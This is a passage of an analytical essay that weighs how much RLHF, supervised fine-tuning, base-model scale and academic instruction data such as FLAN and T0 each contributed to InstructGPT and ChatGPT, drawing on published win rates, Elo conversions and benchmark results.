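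The SFT prompts were also less like the test prompts. Only 11% of them came from customers, compared with 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of PPO's. Ouyang and colleagues made many of the remaining SFT examples by pairing one contractor-written instruction with different sets of worked examples, so the total of 13,000 prompts overstates the variety of the data.

The short length of the demonstrations is another likely problem. Those for contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, while those for customer prompts averaged 88. A model that imitates such data will tend to write short answers, and contractors then judged it on prompts that mostly asked for stories, advertisements and other open-ended writing. In a separate test on toxic language, raters liked the SFT model least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested that it might be producing very short or degenerate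 responses. If contractors share the common preference for fuller answers, longer demonstrations might have closed some of the gap without reinforcement learning.

The SFT model from which PPO started was also different from the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline on the demonstrations for 16 passes. They trained PPO's starting model for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, because that seemed to help PPO. They reported that PPO's results weren't very sensitive to this choice, so it probably matters less than the differences in data.

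OpenAI helped the baselines by using the reward model to choose both GPT-3's few-shot prompt and the final SFT model. For the prompt, two researchers each spent an hour writing prefixes and submitted their best two, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward. The measured gain from PPO is therefore probably a little smaller than it would have been against baselines chosen without preference data. But two hours is a modest search for a prompt, and a customer who spent a week on prompts for one application might have reduced InstructGPT's 71% win rate further.

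### The raters were not the users

The contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing where the customer would use the answer or whether it worked. To limit costs, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. The customers weren't typical of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks.

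While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. InstructGPT still won, which is mild evidence that it had learned more than how to satisfy the training instructions.

InstructGPT had a habit of hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed factors such as the weight of the ball before adding that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Most people would find it more useful to be told simply that the pumpkin gets smashed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model learned to score hedging highly, and PPO reinforced it.

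These limits apply to ChatGPT to different degrees. OpenAI trained it by the same procedure, again using rankings from paid labelers, so the cannonball problem is relevant. But ChatGPT had a newer base model and its demonstrations included whole conversations, so the 73.4% figure can't be applied to it. A stronger SFT stage would leave RLHF less to fix, while a better reward model or more rounds of PPO would let RLHF improve the model more.

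### Adding up the Elo points

Converting these win rates to Elo may not reliably divide InstructGPT's improvement into parts. The last column gives the Elo gap at each end of the margin of error.

| InstructGPT (175B) against | Win rate | Elo gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 301 | 263–346 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 | 156 | 123–191 |
| "Our baseline", almost certainly 175B SFT | 73.4% ± 2 | 176 | 159–195 |

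Plain GPT-3 is 301 points behind InstructGPT. A good prompt reduces the deficit to 156, closing about 48% of the gap without changing the model. This estimate is rough, and taking both margins of error at their extremes gives a range of 27% to 64%. A developer who could write a good prompt therefore already had a substantial part of what SFT and RLHF achieved together. Someone who just types a question into a chat window has written no such prompt, so for that person the full 301 points is closer to the right comparison.

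If InstructGPT is 176 points ahead of the SFT model but only 156 ahead of prompted GPT-3, then the SFT model must be 20 points behind prompted GPT-3. Yet Ouyang and colleagues ranked the SFT model above prompted GPT-3. Sampling error could explain the contradiction, since the two ranges overlap, but only if at least one of the true win rates differs noticeably from its reported value.

A second check on the same data fails by more than sampling error can explain. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's academic tasks, and this model won 29.8% of comparisons with the baseline. InstructGPT won 73.4% against the same baseline. Together, these rates imply a gap of 325 Elo points, so InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When contractors compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78%, a gap of 220 points.

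Either preferences among these models don't fit on a single scale, or the contractors judged the pairs under slightly different conditions. In both cases, comparing two models through a third can produce an error of about 100 points, which is as large as some of the effects in dispute. The data is therefore not precise enough to show that RLHF supplied nearly 60% of InstructGPT's improvement (176 of the 301 points). The 73.4% win rate over SFT is safer to use because it comes from a direct comparison.

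### Benchmarks and compute

The small model didn't beat the large one on standard academic tests. The table gives few-shot scores for four of these tests, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 175B | SFT 175B | PPO 175B | InstructGPT 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
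| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model is at least 11 points behind GPT-3 on all four tests. Post-training made the small model better at answering requests but didn't give it the reading and translation skills of a model more than a hundred times larger. The headline result is about whether a model does what people ask, on prompts where GPT-3's output often wasn't an attempt at the task.

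PPO without pretraining text made the large model score lower than GPT-3 on every test in the table, including 18 points lower on SQuADv2. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss, but raising β to 100 times its normal value did not. Even with the pretraining text, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. On these scores alone, RLHF contributed almost nothing or did harm.

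Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. RLHF therefore used about 12 times as much computation as SFT. These figures leave out the contractors' time, which probably matters more than computation when comparing RLHF with a larger set of demonstrations.

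Ouyang and colleagues concluded from this that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size. They also concluded that improving existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' requests. The advice is sound, but "RLHF" here has to mean the whole procedure, including supervised fine-tuning.

The size comparison also needs care. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general measure for such trade-offs called "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques surveyed improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. InstructGPT's gain looks far larger.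 GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters as the small InstructGPT model, and if OpenAI pretrained both on the same amount of text, GPT-3 also used about 135 times as much compute.

But a gain expressed as equivalent scale depends on how much extra scale would have helped. A base model that responds to the moon-landing prompt with more homework questions may just write better homework questions at ten times the size. When extra scale helps so little, almost any method that gets the model to answer will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. On SQuADv2 or translation, where GPT-3 needs only a few examples to attempt the task, the same post-training made up for much less than a hundredfold difference in size.

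## How much came from scale and a better base model?

OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3 but ChatGPT on a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series, so some of what impressed people about ChatGPT probably came from better pretraining. Any estimate of that share relies on what changed between the two base models and on tests of other models.

### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The reconstruction *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* is the work of Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), who released it 11 days after ChatGPT.

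| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3.5 base | Basis for the GPT-3.5 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in pretraining | no separate code data | a blend of text and code | OpenAI's description, which gives no proportions |
| Newest training text | 2019 | 2021 | OpenAI's description |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | at least 4,096 tokens | Fu and colleagues' figure for code-davinci-002 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | unknown | OpenAI gave no figure |

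The description in the first two rows comes from AIwire (2022), which reported it in the week after ChatGPT's launch.

Newer training text helps because a model trained only on text from 2019 or earlier can't answer questions about Covid vaccines. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A chatbot has to process the earlier conversation again before each reply, and GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds only about 1,500 English words, so it would soon lose the beginning of a long conversation. The larger window also suggests a newly pretrained model, because GPT models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the window, and extending a finished model beyond the positions it was trained on can seriously harm its performance.

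The contribution of training on code is much less certain. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* credits it with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI's earlier code model, Codex, had learned from 159 gigabytes of code, over a quarter of the size of GPT-3's training text, so there was enough to teach something new. GPT-3 had no code training and couldn't reason this way, while Google's PaLM, with a small share of code in its data, could. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They also had to correct a claim that text-davinci-001, which presumably had little code training, couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning at all. It could, but much worse than its successors. Those successors also had newer data and possibly more parameters, so code is only a plausible explanation.

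### Parameter count

Other models suggest that 175 billion parameters weren't enough. Meta's OPT-175B was the same size as GPT-3 and, according to *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reasonable open approximation of it, yet many people who tried OPT thought it "just bad" compared with text-davinci-002. Since text-davinci-002 had both a newer base model and post-training, their reaction doesn't show which of these made it better. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, didn't attract a mass audience either, though it is a less direct comparison because BigScience trained it on text in dozens of languages.

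Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, is a better predictor of performance than model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models with the same loss perform alike on later tasks even when they differ in size and amount of training data. A developer can therefore make up for fewer parameters by training on more text.

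Small models have since overtaken GPT-3 in at least some areas. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. The trained model solved about 72% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems that require the multistep reasoning GPT-3 lacked. But the model specializes in mathematics. Memory for facts depends more on size, so it might well do worse than GPT-3 on obscure history.

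### GPT-4 with and without RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the finished model, a comparison OpenAI never published for ChatGPT. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 tests, including the LSAT, medical questions and sommelier exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. The finished model scored lower on 15 tests and higher on 13. Some changes were large, such as a fall from 90.0% to 76.7% in AP Microeconomics, but that section had only 30 questions, so the difference was four answers.

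The knowledge needed for these exams evidently came from pretraining. Changing the base model made a large difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and the GPT-4 base model scored 86.4%.

The exam result is very weak evidence about ease of use, because the prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, which ordinary users don't supply. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison for the essay questions, which were the part of the exams most like a request to ChatGPT. It presented them as plain instructions and said this method probably favored a model that could follow instructions. Even on multiple-choice questions, post-training made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right, which average scores don't show.

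OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts, a gap of about 149 Elo points. That is close to the 176 points by which InstructGPT beat its SFT baseline. The two figures come from different prompts and raters, and OpenAI had improved both its post-training and its base model for GPT-4. Still, the comparison suggests that raters notice more than post-training.

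### The case that post-training only elicits

According to the elicitation argument, pretraining gives a model its abilities and post-training only makes them appear on request. The GPT-4 exam scores fit this well. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* describes text-davinci-002 as better than its base model, code-davinci-002, when the prompt contains no worked examples and worse when it does. This also fits the argument, because if post-training had added new abilities, text-davinci-002 should have kept its lead once both models had examples to follow. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the stronger claim that post-training teaches little beyond style and format.

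The small size of post-training is weaker evidence than it seems that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, because a small amount of data can teach something entirely new, such as a password. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the number of human examples understates how much practice the model gets.

"Already there" is also ambiguous. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the ability in some sense, but few users would try a hundred times.

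### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Since 2025, researchers have tested the elicitation argument on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or by running unit tests on code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

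1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include a success 99.4% of the time.

The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain these results, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

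"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't add new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did let models solve problems that their base models couldn't.

Chen and colleagues dispute how to interpret the decline in many-attempt scores. In their training runs, the model tried each problem eight times. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score. It can only narrow the range of solutions the model writes, which makes it fail on other problems. On two difficult benchmarks, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised average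 single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that training doesn't have to lower that score, but weaker evidence that it creates wholly new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

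*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that ordinary training stalls because, when no attempt at a problem succeeds, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Those are the problems where the model most needs to learn, and the paper proposes a curriculum as a remedy.

The two camps may partly be describing the same process at different levels. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do, which makes long solutions possible. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the ability to solve the whole problem is, for practical purposes,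 new.

Two literature reviews take a similar middle position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training improves what a base model already does well and may produce new behavior near the limit of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the result depends on the task and the length of training, and that the learned reasoning helps much less with general questions than with questions whose answers can be checked.

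Almost none of this work concerns human preferences, so it applies to ChatGPT only by analogy. RLHF seems even less likely to have added reasoning ability, because its reward model predicted how much a rater would like an answer, and InstructGPT's training penalized departures from the SFT model. The distillation result suggests that the demonstrations were more likely to add ability, because they came from people who could do things the model couldn't, but InstructGPT's were mostly too short to teach much reasoning.

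But RLHF can be important even if the elicitation argument is right. A researcher with an automatic checker can generate 256 solutions and keep the correct one, while someone using ChatGPT usually reads one answer and often can't tell whether it is right. Raising the chance of a good answer from 2% to 60% accounts for most of the model's usefulness to that person, even if the model learned nothing new.

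### Why scale and post-training multiply

A response is useful if the model attempts what the user asked and the attempt is good. Post-training mainly affects whether the model makes the attempt, and pretraining mainly affects how good the attempt is. The table uses invented percentages to show what follows if these two factors are independent.

| Model | Attempts the request | Attempts that are good | Useful responses |
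|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Strong base | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Weak base with post-training | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Strong base with post-training | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |

Improving only the base model adds 8 points, and adding only post-training to the weaker model adds 22.5. Doing both adds 60.5, about twice the sum of the separate gains. On the stronger model, the same post-training adds 52.5 points. Comparing only the two base models would therefore make pretraining look almost unimportant.

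In real models, the effects of the base model and preference training overlap. A stronger base model may be better at predicting that an answer should follow a question, and preference training can improve the answer itself, for instance by making an explanation suit a child. But OpenAI did build models that resemble the two extremes in the table. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was a polite weak model. Raters liked it, but it did poorly on reading and translation tests.

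The base model code-davinci-002 was free to use through the API when ChatGPT came out. Fu and colleagues thought it was probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for both ordinary language and code, but users had to write worked examples into the prompt to get the best results. OpenAI later told customers that base models are not trained to follow instructions, and recommended GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to most of them, on the documentation page for *davinci-002*, a replacement for the original GPT-3 models.

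## Why did FLAN and T0 not lead to an assistant like ChatGPT?

More than a year before ChatGPT, Google's FLAN and the BigScience collaboration's T0 were trained to follow written instructions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Both outscored GPT-3 on many academic tests, but neither became a general assistant. Their training examples are a better explanation for this than SFT itself, so the two models are not strong evidence that ChatGPT needed preference training.

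### Turning datasets into instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They collected 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with blanks that a program fills in from the dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance asking the model to write a film review instead of labeling one.

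Wei and colleagues wanted a model that could do tasks it had not been trained on. To test this, they sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and kept one cluster out of training. For natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, they trained on all the other clusters except the paraphrase datasets, which were too similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" refers to several models.

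When the prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples (the "zero-shot" setting), FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, it did so even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. FLAN did less well on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, where it beat its own base model on only three of seven. An instruction adds little to these tasks because a base model already continues text.

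Much of the gain came from the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, the average score on four held-out clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Before fine-tuning, the base model had the same problem as GPT-3 with the moon-landing prompt. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat." So SFT on academic data could teach a model to do a task instead of continuing the text.

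Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built T0 from the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. Like FLAN, they used 62 datasets in 12 task types, but they reserved four types entirely for testing. They had 36 contributors at 24 institutions write the prompt templates and encouraged them to vary the style. In one template, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether to merge two questions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters.

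### A templated example and a real request

The table compares one of FLAN's templated examples with a prompt that OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble those of their customers.

| | FLAN example | Customer-style request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Here is a goal: Remove smell from garbage disposal." The prompt then asks how to do it and offers two options, grinding ice cubes made of soda or of vinegar. | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
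| Correct answer | The vinegar option, copied word for word | Any five sensible suggestions |
| How to check it | Compare it with the stored answer | Ask a person |

The FLAN example is about a smelly garbage disposal, which plenty of people would ask a chatbot about. But a real user wouldn't supply the answer as one of two options, and would probably want to know how much vinegar to use and what to try next if it didn't work.

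The academic tests didn't measure this kind of help. For T0's multiple-choice tests, Sanh and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model didn't have to write an answer. A model can score well this way without being able to write a useful paragraph.

Wei and colleagues hoped that instruction tuning would make large models more accessible to non-technical users, and they published some open-ended samples. To get a story about carrots, they generated sixteen outputs with a minimum length of 150 and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. The need for a minimum length suggests that FLAN tended to stop early. It also failed at some very simple requests. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

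### OpenAI's test

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from the largest version of T0's data. They used their reward model to pick the best version from each set of training runs, and tested both on the kinds of requests their customers made. For FLAN, the reward model's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more training on the same data would probably not have helped.

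Contractors rated the FLAN and T0 models better than plain GPT-3, about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the model OpenAI had fine-tuned on demonstrations. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 percentage points.

Those two win rates are weak evidence about RLHF, because InstructGPT had different example answers as well as reinforcement learning. The comparison with OpenAI's SFT model is more informative, because all three fine-tuned models started from the same GPT-3 and learned only by imitation. OpenAI used the reward model to select the final version of each. The SFT model won after learning from about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, while the chosen FLAN and T0 models had each trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many.

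Ouyang and colleagues described the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than their SFT model, which seems too generous. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the baseline, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The baseline was almost certainly the SFT model, which would mean contractors preferred it about seven times in ten.

The test favored OpenAI's own data, because the contractors who judged the answers had also written the demonstrations, and the test prompts came from the same web page as some of the training prompts. A company that wanted to label thousands of film reviews might have ranked the models differently. But a general assistant has to handle requests like those of OpenAI's customers, and the academic data was clearly worse for that purpose.

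### Why the academic data did worse

Ouyang and colleagues' first explanation is that academic datasets cover the wrong tasks. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. The table shows how OpenAI's contractors categorized customers' prompts and which FLAN tasks are most similar.

| Type of request | Share of prompts | Most similar tasks in FLAN |
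|---|---|---|
| Generation, such as stories and advertisements | 45.6% | turning structured data into sentences |
| Open questions | 12.4% | trivia and science questions |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | none |
| Chat | 8.4% | two datasets of conversational questions |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | translation |
| Summarization | 4.2% | summarization |
| Classification | 3.5% | sentiment analysis, natural language inference |
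| Other | 3.5% | — |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | reading comprehension |
| Extraction | 1.9% | reading comprehension, in part |

Classification and both kinds of question answering made up about 18% of the prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. This mismatch probably explains much of the result in OpenAI's test. It explains less well why FLAN didn't lead to something like ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's users ask more questions, and FLAN's data was full of questions. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or practical guidance made up about half of ChatGPT messages by mid-2025.

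FLAN's training data contains thousands of very short answers. In one example, the question is what season the Northern Hemisphere has when it tilts toward the Sun, and the whole answer is "summer". That is correct, but a model trained on such answers learns to give a label where a person may want an explanation.

But answer length alone can't explain the SFT model's lead. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports an average answer length of 31 tokens in a later version of FLAN's data. Most of OpenAI's demonstrations were also short, and those for the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens. However, OpenAI's demonstrations covered a much wider range of requests than FLAN's data.

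This supports Ouyang and colleagues' second explanation, that public datasets lack variety in their inputs. Thousands of film reviews in ten templates still amount to one or two kinds of request. Wei and colleagues, who built FLAN, found that using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference, while adding datasets helped a good deal. Sanh and colleagues, who built T0, found that more templates did help, and suggested that theirs were more varied. Neither team tested whether more varied academic prompts would produce better stories or advice.

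The lack of dialogue probably mattered little in OpenAI's test, because only 8.4% of customers' prompts were chat. It would have mattered much more for ChatGPT, which has to keep track of a conversation and answer follow-up questions.

Nobody turned either model into a consumer product. Google didn't release the 137-billion-parameter FLAN, which Wei and colleagues said was costly to serve, and T0 was a set of files for researchers to download. A free chat window would have brought both models more users. But OpenAI's contractors compared only the answers, so the lack of a chat window can't explain why they preferred InstructGPT's. Judging by their ratings, a chat window running the FLAN-tuned GPT-3 would have given everyone roughly what a skilled prompt writer could already get from GPT-3. That would have helped ordinary users, but much less than InstructGPT.

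### More tasks of the same kind

Google then added far more academic tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 1,836 tasks that combines FLAN, T0's prompts and several other sources, and includes examples of chain-of-thought reasoning. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% after training on the new collection and 41.4% after training on the original FLAN data. The higher score was slightly above that of a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned on a different collection of about 2,000 tasks. For all but the smallest model, scores on unfamiliar tasks were still rising when the researchers ran out of tasks to add.

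Google also used the collection to fine-tune PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues cite the resulting model, Flan-PaLM (Chung and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that academic data alone can produce answers to open-ended requests that human raters prefer. OpenAI similarly found that contractors preferred the FLAN-tuned GPT-3 to plain GPT-3. But both comparisons are with a base model that had no post-training, which is easy to beat on open-ended requests. Longpre and colleagues expected human feedback to add to the benefits of their method, and did not determine how far a developer could get without paying people for demonstrations or ratings.

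### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues made the comparison that best separates the effect of the kind of data from that of the training method. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 datasets, without reinforcement learning. They gave each resulting model academic tests and AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the model's answers against those of text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model trained with PPO. The table shows four of the datasets and two mixtures.

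| Training data | Average answer length in the data (tokens) | MMLU | School math problems | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | — | 42.3% | 14.5% | not tested |
| Flan Collection (sample of 100,000) | 31 | 50.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Dolly (written by people) | 91 | 45.6% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant (written by people) | 213 | 43.3% | 15.0% | 58.1% |
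| ShareGPT (users' chats with ChatGPT and other models) | 358 | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| Mixture of human-written and academic data | — | 50.2% | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| The same mixture plus model-written data | — | 49.3% | 40.5% | 56.5% |

The Flan data produced the highest MMLU score of any dataset and the lowest win rate. This sample came from the expanded collection, so a shortage of academic tasks doesn't explain the low win rate. Open Assistant hardly improved the MMLU score but raised the win rate to 58.1%. ShareGPT did better still, but its answers came partly from ChatGPT, so some of RLHF's influence may have reached the model through them. Open Assistant is the cleaner comparison because people wrote its conversations. But human authorship wasn't enough by itself, since people also wrote Dolly's data and its win rate was low.

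Part of the gap comes from the judge, GPT-4, which probably rewarded length as well as quality. Across the 12 datasets and the mixtures, a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. By the Elo formula, the Open Assistant model was about 650 points ahead of the Flan model. Dubois and colleagues had changed one model's rating by more than 300 points just by asking it for longer or shorter answers. The two experiments used different judges and models, so the comparison is rough, but length could plausibly account for a large part of the gap.

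Wang and colleagues' human evaluation also suggests that win rates undervalue academic data. They asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer, judged on its own, did what the prompt asked without significant errors or repetition. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human-written and academic mixture gave acceptable answers more often than a 7-billion-parameter model whose training also included model-written data. The larger model's size surely helped it give correct answers, but the smaller model had the higher win rate when GPT-4 only had to choose the more appealing of two answers.

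The failure of FLAN and T0 to lead to an assistant is therefore evidence against using academic datasets as an assistant's main training data, not against SFT. On both GPT-3 and LLaMA, changing only the prompts and example answers greatly changed how much judges liked the result. Neither experiment shows that better examples could have replaced RLHF, but a developer who saw FLAN's weaknesses in 2021 could have responded by collecting better examples.

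Academic data can still be useful as part of a mixture. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the most broadly capable model would learn from both academic tasks and customers' requests, and Wang and colleagues trained their Tülu models on such a mixture, which included the Flan data, worked reasoning, human-written conversations and ShareGPT. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu had the best average score in their comparison, and solved 40.5% of the school math problems, compared with 27.0% for the model trained only on ShareGPT. But its win rate was 14 points lower than the ShareGPT model's, so a developer who looked only at preferences would have left out the academic data.

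## What did RLHF change between OpenAI's two models of 2022?

The closest public equivalent to comparing ChatGPT with and without RLHF is comparing two models that OpenAI sold through its API, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first with FeedME, a supervised method, and the second with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It probably built both on code-davinci-002, a base model trained on code. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, later used the same comparison to argue about how much the method had mattered. The newer model was much better at some tasks when the prompt contained only an instruction, and it wrote longer answers and followed requests about form more closely. However, OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two, so RLHF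 may not account for all of the improvement.

### How FeedME works

FeedME trains a model to imitate human demonstrations and top-rated model answers. Suppose four models answer the moon-landing prompt, and raters score the answers 7, 6, 4 and 1. OpenAI adds only the answer rated 7 to the training data and discards the rest. A reward model would also learn from the others, including the answer rated 6, which may have been nearly as good, and the one rated 1, which may have ignored the question.

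FeedME is still closely related to reinforcement learning. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters in the direction

E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)].

Here y is an answer that the model in training writes to a prompt x, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and π(y|x) is the probability the model assigned to it. The gradient, ∇, gives the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. If answers that raters scored 7 get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, only the top-rated answers contribute to the average, and the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those answers.

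The remaining difference is that in reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers after each update, so one improvement can lead to the next. FeedME instead trains on a fixed collection of answers. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said these came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. A FeedME model can learn to imitate the best answers in the collection, but the procedure doesn't reward it for writing better ones.

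### The model that people took for RLHF

For most of 2022, many researchers outside OpenAI believed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The footnote in OpenAI's January announcement about a different training method was easy to miss.

The LessWrong author who corrected this mistake had made it in a post originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, even when many different answers would do. The author had found this and other odd behavior in text-davinci-002 and discussed it with dozens of people over several months, none of whom questioned that RLHF was the cause. After several sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for this model, the author took "due to RLHF" out of the title and told readers to replace "RLHF" in the text with "mystery method". OpenAI then identified the method as FeedME in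 its "Model index for researchers".

The observations still held after the correction, but their cause was less clear. The author noted that models trained with RLHF also show mode collapse. Imitating a narrow set of top-rated answers might be enough to cause it, or text-davinci-002 might have learned it from answers written by RLHF models. OpenAI didn't publish the FeedME data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

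The index was also the first public document to use the name GPT-3.5. Until then, outsiders generally didn't know that text-davinci-002 had a newer base model than GPT-3. Anyone who had compared the two and credited RLHF with the improvement had therefore overlooked the new base model, as well as mistaking FeedME for RLHF.

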